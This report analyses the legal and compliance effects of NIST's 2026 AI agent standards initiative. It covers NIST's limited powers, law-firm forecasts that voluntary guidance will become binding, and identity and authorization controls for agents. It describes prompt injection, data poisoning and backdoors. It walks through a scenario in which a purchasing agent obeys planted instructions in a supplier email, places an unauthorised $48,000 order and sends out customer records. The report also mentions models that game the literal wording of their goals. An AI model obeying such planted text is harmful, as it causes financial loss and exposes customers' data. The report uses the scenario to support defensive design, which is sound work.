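# Legal and compliance implications of NIST's 2026 AI agent standards work for businesses

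## The February 2026 initiative and NIST's legal powers

The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that studies measurement and writes technical standards and guidance. NIST launched it on 17 February 2026 to encourage common technical standards for AI agents. AI agents are systems that use an AI model to take actions through software tools, such as placing orders or sending messages, with limited human review. The initiative imposes no duty on any company, because NIST does not regulate private business and its publications for industry are voluntary.

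When NIST asked for comments on how companies should identify their agents and control what those agents may do, the law firm Hogan Lovells still described the comment period as a chance to influence "future compliance expectations". A voluntary document can gain legal weight in ways that NIST does not control. A court may accept it as evidence of what a careful company does, or a legislature may offer a defence to companies that follow it. Customers can write it into contracts, and a regulator with enforcement powers may come to expect companies to follow it. How much legal weight the work on agents can gain depends first on what NIST has published and in what form, and by early December 2026 it had published less than some commentary had promised.

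### Agents, developers and deployers

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 8 January, gives the fullest official definition of an agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued the request. CAISI leads the initiative within NIST and, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It defines an AI agent system as having at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

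The scaffolding separates an agent from a chatbot. A language model alone only produces text in response to text. When the model in an agent requests a stock check or a purchase, the scaffolding runs that request in another program and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. This cycle may repeat many times before a person looks at anything.

NIST limited its January questions to agents whose actions make persistent changes outside the agent. It excluded chatbots and systems that look up documents to answer questions, unless they are set up to act autonomously. A customer-service bot that explains a returns policy is therefore outside the scope of the request until it can issue refunds on its own. A company can better judge which of its systems this guidance concerns by what each one can change than by the product's name.

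In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) repeated the same definition almost word for word, but called the systems "SI agents". The new term follows an executive order of 29 September, in which President Trump told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as Hendrix recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), but in NIST's documents the term also covers ordinary AI systems. The order left existing legal definitions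 unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*.

A developer builds the model or the agent product, and a deployer is the business that uses the agent. Suppose a wholesale distributor buys a purchasing agent from a software vendor, and the vendor's product runs on a model from an AI laboratory. The laboratory and the vendor are both developers. The distributor is the deployer, and it decides which mailboxes the agent can read, how much the agent can spend and who reviews the orders. A company that builds its own agent on a licensed model is both a developer and a deployer.

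NIST wanted different information from developers and deployers. On the identity paper, Hogan Lovells advised developers to explain how their agents handle authentication, auditing and planted instructions, and advised deployers to describe their uses of agents, the risks, and how the agents fit into the company's systems. In the January notice, NIST also asked what documentation an upstream developer could supply so that companies further down the chain can judge an agent's security. The answer matters to the distributor in the example because it can't inspect the model and knows little about how the vendor tested the product.

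### The announcement and its three pillars

CAISI gave an economic reason for the initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says that agents can already work for hours, write code, manage calendars and shop, but that their usefulness depends on how well they connect to outside systems and internal data. CAISI expected a fragmented market and slow adoption unless companies trust agents and agents from different suppliers work together. It also spoke of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute on national security, focused on the rivalry with China. Its *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) presents the programme as a response to Chinese firms' new agent products and to the strong position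 of Chinese organisations in international standards bodies.

NIST's announcement uses the language of industrial policy. NIST wants businesses to use agents and treats security largely as a condition for that use. The announcement does not propose minimum legal duties.

The work has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out in a little more detail:

1. Industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform the standards that industry develops. With other agencies, it also works to keep American leadership in the international bodies.
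2. Open protocols. A protocol is a shared set of rules by which programs exchange messages. NIST tries to identify and reduce barriers to protocols that let agents work together, while the National Science Foundation, which funds research, invests in the open-source projects behind them.
3. Research on security and identity. NIST studies how to establish which agent is acting, and develops security evaluations that could inform protocol design and help customers compare products.

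The third pillar is the most relevant to the decisions deployers make every week. It was also the first to have a document ready, a concept paper from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on agent identity and authorization that was open for comment until 2 April.

NIST promised "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" in the months ahead without naming any. Meta Intelligence, a technology website, reported that NIST planned to release a first "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the fourth quarter of 2026, and that the initiative had adopted two existing industry protocols, A2A and MCP, as baselines. Neither the announcement nor NIST's description of the initiative's three pillars supports either claim. Meta Intelligence also misstates the pillars, listing them as interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation, which is a further reason to distrust its other claims.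 A business has no reason to put the profile in a compliance calendar until NIST announces it.

### The January questions and the spring listening sessions

In January, about six weeks before the launch, CAISI published a request for information, in which an agency asks the public for facts and opinions without proposing a rule. CAISI asked about dangers that come from the model inside an agent, not flaws that agents share with all software. Some of these dangers are attacks. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions where the agent will read them, such as in an email, and the agent follows them. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the model's training data. Someone may also build a hidden backdoor into the model. CAISI also asked about models that do harm without being compromised, for example by satisfying the literal wording of a goal in a way its author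 never intended.

CAISI asked how mature the available safeguards are, including human approval for consequential actions, restrictions on data and tools, and continuous monitoring. It also asked whether companies can reverse an agent's unwanted actions, and whether monitoring an agent's surroundings raises legal or privacy problems. In its press release on the request, NIST (2026) said the answers would inform "voluntary guidelines and best practices".

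Comments closed on 9 March. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026) counts over 80 substantive comments, though the total on the official docket, NIST-2025-0035, may be higher. According to the paper, commenters most often wanted NIST to extend what it already has rather than build a new regime. Amazon, Microsoft and the trade association USTelecom were among those who wanted additions for agents to existing texts, including the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIST's voluntary guide of January 2023 to managing AI risks, and the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a similar guide to security first issued in 2014. The additions would be profiles or control overlays, which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system.

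That preference matters to lawyers because a supplement to the CSF would add to a document that many companies already claim to follow, whereas a wholly new framework for agents would have no history in contracts or statutes.

NIST published its review of the comments in the spring as report AI 800-5. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Commenters also broadly agreed that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help with sharing information, and promote standards. The report is final, but it summarises commenters' views, so including a practice that many of them favoured does not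 make it NIST's advice.

CAISI planned virtual listening sessions for April 2026 on health care, financial services and education. In NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, it asked organisations to apply with a page or less on what was stopping them from using AI. It wanted to hear about failures as well as successes, and said places were limited. On 6 May Stevie Bergman, CAISI's head of applied systems, told a Washington conference that adopters need ways to judge which AI system suits their purpose, GovCIO Media reported. NIST has posted no findings on its page for the sessions. A bank or hospital could not have inferred supervisory duties from such findings anyway, because CAISI's subject was barriers to adoption and the regulators of those industries work under separate laws.

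### What NIST may and may not do

The January notice cites two passages of title 15 of the US Code as its authority. Under section 278h-1(b), NIST supports measurement research and the development of best practices for AI systems, including their safety and robustness to attack. Under sections 272(b) and (c), NIST's functions include compiling data, providing a clearinghouse of scientific information and helping industry improve the quality of its products.

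These powers allow NIST to study and to help, but not to inspect a private company's agents, demand its records, order it to switch an agent off or fine it. NIST can do nothing if the distributor in the example never reads its documents. If the agent then causes a loss, the distributor may have to answer to a court, a customer, an insurer or an agency with enforcement powers.

Federal law requires federal agencies, unlike private firms, to apply certain NIST security standards to their own information systems, and some of those requirements apply to companies through government contracts. CAISI also tests advanced models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes its part in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, along with a reported plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. The testing concerns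 the laboratories that build the most capable models and gives NIST no authority to supervise an ordinary business that buys an agent.

Much of the confusion about the initiative comes from the word "standard", which people use for at least three kinds of text.

A NIST guideline, such as the AI RMF, is advice that a company may follow in full, in part or not at all. NIST drafts its guidelines, usually takes public comment on them, and can revise or withdraw them.

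A consensus standard is a specification that participants in a private body agree on under that body's procedures. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit, maintains standards that websites and apps use to establish who is logging in and what they may do. It also submitted its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) to NIST's consultation. Nobody has to adopt a consensus standard either, though a vendor that ignores a widely used one may be unable to connect its product to other vendors' products. Under the first pillar, NIST writes guidelines to inform this kind of work and leaves industry to lead on the standards themselves.

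A regulation is law that an agency issues under authority from Congress, normally after publishing a proposal and considering comments. The agency can penalise those who break it. One example is the Security Rule for electronic health records, which the Department of Health and Human Services enforces under the health-privacy statute HIPAA. NIST's January notice did not propose a rule and does not have to lead to one, though it looked a little like the start of this process because it appeared in the Federal Register with a docket number and a deadline.

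When a regulator or contract requires companies to follow a NIST guideline, those companies must comply, even though the guideline's text hasn't changed. Their obligation comes from the regulator or contract, and everyone else's obligations stay the same.

### What NIST issued between February and December 2026

After the comment review, NIST staff began a series of blog posts on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed two months later. The October practices on incidents, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), came out as version 1.0.

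*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft released in November, catalogues attacks on AI systems and defences against them. NIST had published a report under the same title in 2025. The new draft concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) said the draft was meant to give other standards and future practice guides a common language.

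Apart from the control overlays, the main items are these:

| Date in 2026 | Item | Status |
|---|---|---|
| By 17 February | Concept paper on agent identity and authorization | Draft for comment, closed 2 April |
| 17 February | Launch of the initiative, NIST | Announcement, no guidance |
| Spring | Review of comments on agent security (AI 800-5), Riggs and colleagues | Final, a summary of opinion |
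| 27 August | First post on agent identity, Fisher | Blog |
| October | Incident practices, NIST, NSA and CISA | Final (version 1.0), voluntary |
| 27 October | Second post on agent identity, Booth | Blog |
| 9 November | Catalogue of attacks and defences (SP 2400-102), Hamin | Initial public draft, comments until 18 December |

The October text is the only finished item in the table that recommends practices. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but added that the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. A distributor with an AI purchasing agent might borrow from it, but doesn't closely match the description.

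The November draft is more relevant to the distributor's problem because it deals with how outsiders attack agents. Its wording can still change, so a company that writes the draft into a supplier contract should specify the version. Otherwise, the parties may later dispute which text they meant.

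## The claim that voluntary guidance becomes a compliance baseline

Nine days after NIST launched the initiative, Loring and Lee (2026), both lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, advised businesses to treat it as a compliance requirement while it was still technically voluntary. Their article, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, also appeared in the National Law Review (2026) that day. They predicted what lawyers sometimes call a de facto compliance baseline, a set of practices that no law requires but that a company suffers legal or commercial loss for ignoring.

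### The predicted path from guidance to obligation

Loring and Lee think so many companies will adopt NIST's voluntary standards that the market will come to expect them. They expect industry regulators to then write the standards into their own requirements, and plaintiffs' lawyers to cite them in negligence suits as evidence of how a careful company behaves. At that point, they argue, the voluntary standards will have become "effectively mandatory through liability exposure and contractual requirements".

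They expected sector-specific guidance to start appearing by the end of 2026 and regulators to adopt it in 2027. They also predicted that whatever NIST published in 2026 would appear in compliance frameworks, vendor questionnaires and litigation by 2027.

Loring and Lee's main evidence is the history of the AI RMF, which they say went from an explicitly voluntary text to executive orders, state laws and federal procurement requirements within 18 months. They also cite a survey by the software company Gravitee, in which only 14.4% of organisations reported that their agents go live with full security approval. The survey suggests many companies have weak controls, but it can't show that courts or regulators will respond by adopting NIST's texts. Loring and Lee also point to Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over how Perplexity's agent identified itself. Amazon sued in November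 2025, three months before the initiative existed, so it evidently didn't need a NIST standard for agents to do so.

Pillsbury, another law firm, covered the same NIST documents before the March comment deadline and predicted much less. It told clients that NIST's work was not binding regulation but "may serve as a precursor" to guidance that influences procurement, supplier checks and, potentially, what supervisors expect in regulated industries such as finance. Pillsbury gave no date for any of this and did not mention negligence suits, which is partly why its forecast is hard to refute.

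### Four meanings of "baseline"

The two firms use similar vocabulary for quite different legal effects, which are easier to see in a concrete case. Suppose the distributor with the AI purchasing agent tells the agent to spend no more than $5,000, but puts that limit only in the agent's written instructions. The agent reads a doctored supplier email. It then places a $48,000 order with a genuine supplier and sends 10,000 customer records to the email's author. The distributor had ignored everything NIST published about agents, and this could hurt it in four ways:

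| Meaning of "baseline" | Who can act on it | What the distributor could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in court | An injured customer who sues; the judge or jury decides how much the NIST text counts | Damages, if the customer also proves the rest of the case |
| Statutory defence | Nobody can enforce it; the distributor raises it when someone sues | The defence, so that it must fight the claim on ordinary terms |
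| Contract term | The other party to the contract | Damages, compensation for the other party's losses, or the contract itself |
| Regulator's expectation | An agency with authority over the distributor, acting under its own statute | The cost of an investigation, an order to change its practices, sometimes a fine |

As soon as NIST publishes a document, plaintiffs can cite it and companies can write it into contracts. A statutory defence is available only after a legislature enacts it. Regulators can act only if an existing law already covers the conduct or if they make a new rule.

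Loring and Lee present these effects as stages of one process, with market adoption first and regulation and lawsuits after it, but one can occur without the others. A large customer may insist on NIST's practices in an industry that no regulator supervises closely, and a state may offer a defence for following a framework that few companies have adopted. Hearing that NIST's work is "becoming mandatory" is therefore of little use to a business, which needs to know whether it is subject to a particular contract, statute or regulator.

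### How the Cybersecurity Framework gained legal weight

The CSF has the longest record. President Obama ordered it in February 2013 for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, and NIST published the first version in February 2014. That December, Congress directed NIST to keep supporting voluntary, industry-led cybersecurity standards of this kind.

Regulators took an interest in the CSF fairly soon but did not require companies to use it. In June 2015 the federal banking regulators released a self-assessment tool with questions matched to the CSF, and they described use of the tool as voluntary. In August 2016 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brings data-security cases against ordinary companies, wrote that there was no such thing as "complying" with the CSF. They explained that the framework is a way to organise decisions about risk, not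 a checklist.

In May 2017, 39 months after the CSF was published, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. The order did not bind private businesses. In November 2018, almost five years after publication, an Ohio law took effect that gives companies a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to the CSF or another listed framework.

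NIST issued version 2.0 of the CSF in February 2024, and most private companies still have no general legal duty to follow it. The framework has gained legal weight in several places, as one would expect from Loring and Lee's argument, but this took years. Ohio law rewards companies for following the framework but does not punish them for ignoring it.

### The AI RMF's shorter history

The AI RMF appeared in legal texts faster. NIST released it in January 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI drew on it in October 2023, and in May 2024 Colorado's governor signed an AI act that named it. Loring and Lee are therefore right that both the order and the act came within 18 months of its release.

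However, neither text had much lasting effect on companies in that period. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and Colorado's act had not taken effect when Loring and Lee cited it in February 2026. A Texas law lets a company rely on a companion to the AI RMF as part of a defence, but it took effect in January 2026, almost three years after NIST published the framework. That is about twice the interval Loring and Lee give.

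They cite no document to support their claim about federal procurement. Federal agencies use the framework for their own AI. In slides from 2026, Schlenoff, a NIST official, described plans to help agencies use it when they carry out the White House budget office's guidance. Requiring contractors to follow it would be a further step. In May 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still listed the framework as non-binding and voluntary in its entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

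A NIST text can become compulsory much sooner when a powerful buyer wants it. In June 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. The Defense Department put it into contract rules within months and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement it. But SP 800-171 was written for contractors from the start, whereas NIST leaves AI agent standards to industry.

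### NIST guidance that stayed voluntary

Loring and Lee base their argument on a framework that succeeded. NIST publishes many guidelines, and most never make it into a statute. In 2021, for example, it issued *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, on how AI systems should explain their outputs. The principles address questions that matter to courts and regulators, but they seem to have had little effect on American law.

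The NIST Privacy Framework of January 2020, modelled on the CSF, is a middle case. No general federal rule obliges private companies to use it, but Tennessee's privacy law offers a defence to companies whose privacy programmes reasonably conform to it. The framework has hardly any legal value in most other states.

The precedent Loring and Lee cite shows that a voluntary NIST text can enter the law, but not how likely any particular text is to do so. They do not attempt a fair test of the argument, which would take all of NIST's guidelines from a given period and count how many gained legal weight, in which of the four ways, and how quickly.

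### The claim about the AI Litigation Task Force

Loring and Lee write that the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force is "explicitly looking for recognized consensus standards" to help define reasonable care in federal enforcement actions. If this is true, the federal government would be directly involved in turning voluntary guidance into a compliance baseline, but they cite no source for the claim.

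In an executive order published on 16 December 2025, President Trump told the Attorney General to create the task force, "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation (Federal Register, 2025). The grounds he listed were that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

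The Attorney General set up the task force on 9 January 2026 in a one-page memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which gives it the same sole responsibility as the order does. Neither document mentions reasonable care or technical standards for companies. The Department of Justice's *Select Publications*, a selective list of the Attorney General's memoranda and letters through August 2026, includes no later document on the task force.

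On the published record, Loring and Lee are wrong about this. The task force exists to sue states, and it has no stated role in judging whether a distributor supervised its purchasing agent properly.

The task force's actual work may even reduce the legal weight of NIST's texts. In the order, President Trump singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of excessive state regulation. Loring and Lee cite the same law, the Colorado AI Act, as proof that voluntary NIST guidance becomes law. If the task force succeeds against such laws, companies could lose some of the provisions that reward them for following NIST's guidance.

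### Justice Department policy on guidance documents

The Department of Justice has a policy on how its lawyers may use other agencies' guidance, and the policy has changed with each recent administration. Officials restricted the use of guidance in enforcement in 2017 and 2018. The department added the restrictions to its manual in 2018 and to the Code of Federal Regulations in 2020, according to a 2021 department memorandum that loosened them. The department's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025) withdrew the 2021 memorandum. Burba and Mathur (2025), in *DOJ's Shifting View of Guidance Documents*, interpreted the withdrawal as reviving the substance of the 2017 and 2018 restrictions.

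The Department of Justice's *Limitations on Issuance and Use of Guidance Documents*, which the department updated in September 2026, contains the current rules. Department lawyers must prove that a defendant violated a statute or regulation and may not bring a case based solely on a failure to follow guidance. They may still use guidance as evidence. If a statute or regulation makes professional or industry standards relevant, they can offer a guidance document to show what those standards are, and the defendant can respond with other evidence.

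In the manual's opioid example, a doctor who prescribes more than federal health guidelines recommend has not broken the law by doing so, but prosecutors may use the guidelines to help show that the prescriptions fell outside the usual course of professional practice, which is a legal test. Prosecutors could in principle use a NIST text on agents the same way, since the manual's definition of guidance covers policy on technical issues. They would first need a law that has a comparable test and covers what the agent did.

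The manual is more worrying for companies that promise to follow NIST guidance. A company may be liable if it knowingly breaks a government contract that requires it to follow a guidance document. A company that falsely certifies compliance to get paid can face a fraud case in which the guidance helps prove that the certification was false. Such cases often arise under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages. Foley's *Renewed Prohibition on Use of Sub-Regulatory Guidance* (2025) identified that statute as the area where the policy change could matter most.

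If the distributor wins a federal supply contract by certifying that it follows NIST's guidance on agents when it does not, it takes on a legal risk that it would have avoided by not certifying. Companies that rush to advertise "NIST alignment" because a law firm calls it the coming baseline should check that they can prove the claim.

An older policy comes somewhat closer to what Loring and Lee describe. In an archived paper from the previous administration, the Department of Justice listed a requirement that prosecutors consider how well a company manages AI risks when assessing its compliance efforts in a corporate crime or antitrust investigation. That policy applied to companies already under investigation and did not involve the task force.

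### Federal opposition to new mandates

The December 2025 order is also a reason to doubt the wider forecast. In it, President Trump made it federal policy to have a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and told the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, to identify onerous state AI laws. A federal regulator that turned NIST's guidelines into new duties in 2027 would be acting against its own administration's policy.

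This weakens the part of Loring and Lee's argument that depends on federal regulators. It has much less effect on the parts about contracts and private lawsuits, because customers can demand better controls without federal approval and negligence is mostly a matter of state law. State statutes also remain in force under the order unless the task force persuades a court to block them or Congress overrides them.

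The order also does not rule out every federal requirement. President Trump asked for a legislative proposal for a uniform national framework, and he told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He also said the proposal should not override otherwise lawful state laws on how state governments buy and use AI, so a state could still require its suppliers to follow NIST's practices for agents.

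### Unfinished texts

A judge deciding what a careful company does with its agents needs a document with definite advice, and NIST has produced few so far. NIST (2026) called its work on agent identity a "potential project" when it released the February concept paper, and asked organisations how they use agents, what new problems agents bring and which standards they rely on. Blog posts like those by Fisher and Booth don't go through public comment, and the November catalogue of attacks is still a draft.

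The precedent, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is itself being revised, according to a notice on its web page. The White House ordered the revision in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks in slides from March. Contracts that name the AI RMF therefore need to specify a version, as do contracts that use the November draft.

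The October practices on incidents are better placed to become a baseline. They are final, and NIST, NSA and CISA linked them to CSF 2.0 with references to its controls throughout. A company that already organises its security around the CSF could add them at modest cost, and Loring and Lee's whole sequence depends on that kind of adoption. But the links do not oblige anyone who has promised to follow the CSF to follow the practices too. If a contract requires the CSF, a later document that refers to the CSF adds nothing to that contract unless the parties agree.

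### Law firms' interest in urgency

Law firms earn money when clients worry about compliance. Loring and Lee recommend that companies build a governance framework for agents and re-examine their supplier contracts. Their article ends by inviting readers to send questions to Jones Walker's AI team. Pillsbury suggests hiring lawyers to help with comments to NIST and offers its own team.

This commercial interest is a reason to check the claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. It also can't fully explain why Jones Walker went further, since Pillsbury sells the same kind of service and wrote a more cautious analysis. Much of the advice is sensible whatever NIST does, because a company that doesn't know how many agents it runs or what they can access already has a problem.

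Repeating the exaggeration may do more harm than the original did. In March, Nemko Digital wrote in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) that the initiative treats the risks of agents as "a regulatory compliance obligation", close to the wording Loring and Lee had used three weeks earlier. Nemko Digital belongs to a testing and certification group, which also stands to gain if businesses think the matter is urgent. A manager who finds the same statement on several professional websites may take it for independent confirmation, even though every version could come from one article.

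### The forecasts against the record to December 2026

Loring and Lee tied their forecast of sector guidance to the April listening sessions. With less than a month left in the year, NIST has not produced that guidance or posted any findings from the sessions. Its publications on agents cover technical problems such as identity, attacks and incidents, and none of the main ones is specific to one industry.

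NIST has also not settled who answers for an agent's actions, the question Loring and Lee thought most urgent. It held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May and published a report on it in November. The accompanying bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work. NIST has no power to decide who pays, so any answer it gives would probably concern who does what during an incident.

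The predictions for 2027 are still open, but the precedents suggest that some are much more likely than others. The AI RMF took nine months to reach an executive order and 16 months to reach a signed state law. If the October incident practices followed the same timeline, they would appear in an executive order in about July 2027 and in a state statute in about February 2028. At the CSF's pace, a legal defence under state law would arrive in 2031. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they make it doubtful that regulators will widely adopt NIST's agent texts in 2027.

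Vendor questionnaires could change much sooner, because a purchasing department can add a question about agent permissions or logs at any time. Loring and Lee reported in February, without giving figures, that buyers were already asking in their requests for proposals for compliance with MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to data and tools. A plaintiff's lawyer can also attach the October practices to a complaint today, but a judge would still have to decide whether practices written mainly for other kinds of organisation are a fair standard for the distributor.

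## The controls NIST describes for agents: identity, permission and records

For an ordinary deployer, most of NIST's recommendations on agents concern access: how a company tells its agents apart from its staff, what it lets each agent do, and what records it keeps. NIST opened the subject on 5 February 2026, shortly before it launched the initiative, with a concept paper called *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. They wrote it for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products.

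### What the terms mean

Booth and colleagues use several terms that sound alike, and they don't define all of them. The terms refer to different controls, so a company can get one right and still fail at another.

Identification means giving the agent a label that no other user or program has, such as "purchasing-agent-02". Authentication means proving that the program using the label is that agent, usually with a secret cryptographic key. Authorization means deciding what the agent may do once authenticated. The distributor might let it read stock levels and place orders but not open the payroll files.

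Delegation connects the agent to a person who gives it some authority for a task, such as a purchasing manager who asks it to restock printer paper. In impersonation, the agent instead signs in as the manager, and other systems can't tell the two apart.

Logging means recording who did what and when. Non-repudiation is harder, because it requires proof of an action that the party cannot later deny. A log that an administrator can edit without being detected doesn't provide it. A company gets closer if the agent signs each entry with a key that nobody else holds, and if copies are stored where neither the agent nor its operators can alter them. Even then, the signature proves only which key was used to approve an order, not that anyone at the company wanted the goods.

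Authentication does not stop a prompt injection, because the genuine agent carries out the outsider's planted instructions using its own key. The company then depends on authorization to limit the damage and on its records to explain it. Booth and colleagues seem to have had this in mind, since they asked both how to prevent injections and how to reduce the harm after one succeeds.

### The concept paper and the project that followed

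The concept paper proposes a laboratory demonstration with five areas of interest. Four correspond roughly to the terms above: telling agents apart from people, controlling what agents may do, linking them to the users who delegate to them, and logging their actions. The fifth is tracking where an agent's instructions and data came from, so that a system can check the source before it allows an action. For example, a system might allow a purchase that began with a manager's request but block one that began with a line in an outsider's email.

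Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where a company has more control over the agents and the systems they use. The distributor's purchasing agent fits that description. They suggested demonstrating agents in everyday office work, security analysis and software development. Purchasing isn't on the list, though it is much like the office work.

Much of the paper consists of questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to apply least privilege, the rule that a user gets only the access a task needs, to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The paper also lists standards that the project might use but doesn't recommend a particular way to combine them, so a company would struggle to say whether it or a competitor complies with the paper.

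The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, still described the demonstration as "planned". In mid-November, NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the project as soliciting comments. NCCoE had released a summary of the responses on a new online resource hub and replaced its fixed comment period with rolling feedback, but it had not yet released the draft project description.

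NCCoE would then have to find collaborators, build the demonstration and write the practice guide that Booth and colleagues call the project's ultimate deliverable. Nine months after the concept paper, NIST had not published even a draft description of what it would build. The outcome may still be "one of the primary federal reference architectures" for governing agents in businesses, as IDMWORKS, an identity-management company, predicted on its blog.

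Companies that want definite advice now will find more of it in NIST's general documents on access. Booth and colleagues name several, including Special Publication (SP) 800-207 on "zero trust", an approach in which systems check each request instead of trusting everything inside the company's network. They also name SP 800-63-4, the current Digital Identity Guidelines. In the comments on CAISI's separate January request, the Technology Policy Institute found a consensus that SP 800-63 is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. NIST wrote it mainly for identifying people online.

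### The August and October blog posts

NIST staff gave more direct advice in August. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on the comments and on talks with industry, and argued that companies were repeating old mistakes in their hurry to use agents. They warned against five practices:

1. Sharing credentials, as when an employee gives an agent a personal or company password.
2. Using static, long-lived keys, which anyone who finds them can use.
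3. Granting broad access, which gives an agent more ways to do damage while it looks for a path to its goal.
4. Running an agent on an employee's computer under that employee's account.
5. Relying too heavily on human approval.

The fifth warning is about overusing human approval, the safeguard that many managers would think of first. Fisher and Galluzzo don't reject it, but they compare too many requests with "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has stolen a password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop. If an agent asks permission for every small step, its user can get used to clicking "allow" without reading. The company's record of approval is then very weak evidence of what the user understood.

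They also mention a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that lets an agent ask its user for more information partway through a task, such as which size of carton to order. But an agent could also use it to ask for a password, which would bring back the credential sharing that the company was trying to avoid. Under MCP's specification, the feature should not be used for sensitive information.

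Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy followed on 27 October with a post on design tenets for systems that manage agent identities, which Fisher and Galluzzo had announced in August as a post on the principles behind durable agent design. Booth, Fisher and Galluzzo also wrote the concept paper with Joshua Roberts, so the two posts are a fair guide to where the project is heading. However, both are blog posts and do not commit NIST to any particular recommendations in the practice guide.

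### The distributor's agent with a borrowed login

The distributor's loss could result from several of these mistakes at once. Suppose the purchasing manager enters their own username and password in the new agent's settings to get it running by the end of the week. The manager's account can place large orders, open the customer database and send email to anyone. The $5,000 spending limit appears only in the prompt, the agent's written instructions.

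An outsider has added instructions to the supplier email, below an ordinary price list, to order a large quantity of stock and send the customer list to an outside address for "account verification". The agent does both, and the genuine supplier has no reason to suspect the $48,000 order it receives.

The spending limit failed because it was only text for the model to read. Models don't reliably separate their operator's instructions from instructions in the material they process, and here the model followed the email. The $5,000 limit wasn't built into the ordering system, which received a valid order from a manager whose account was allowed to place one.

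The records are almost as serious a problem as the loss. The ordering system logged the $48,000 order under the manager's name, and the database logged the export of customer records under the same name. The manager may truthfully say they were in a meeting at the time, but neither log distinguishes the manager from the agent. The distributor might find the explanation in the vendor's record of the agent's activity, if the vendor kept one and will hand it over.

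Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a similar failure without an attacker. A company in a hurry runs a procurement agent on an existing service account (a login meant for software) that has broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break the company's rules. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the change automatically. Investigators have chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but no single source that clearly shows what happened.

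Bradshaw's case shows that a service account can cause much the same confusion as a borrowed human password if several programs share it or if it has too many permissions. Fisher and Galluzzo make the related point that replacing old keys with modern access systems doesn't by itself fix overly broad access.

### The same agent with its own credential

In the second version, the distributor registers the agent as a separate user with its own key and makes the manager responsible for it. When the manager gives the agent a task, the company's identity system issues a token, a small signed file that works like a temporary pass. The token contains the identities of the agent and the manager, the permitted actions and an expiry time. Every system the agent contacts checks the token before acting on a request.

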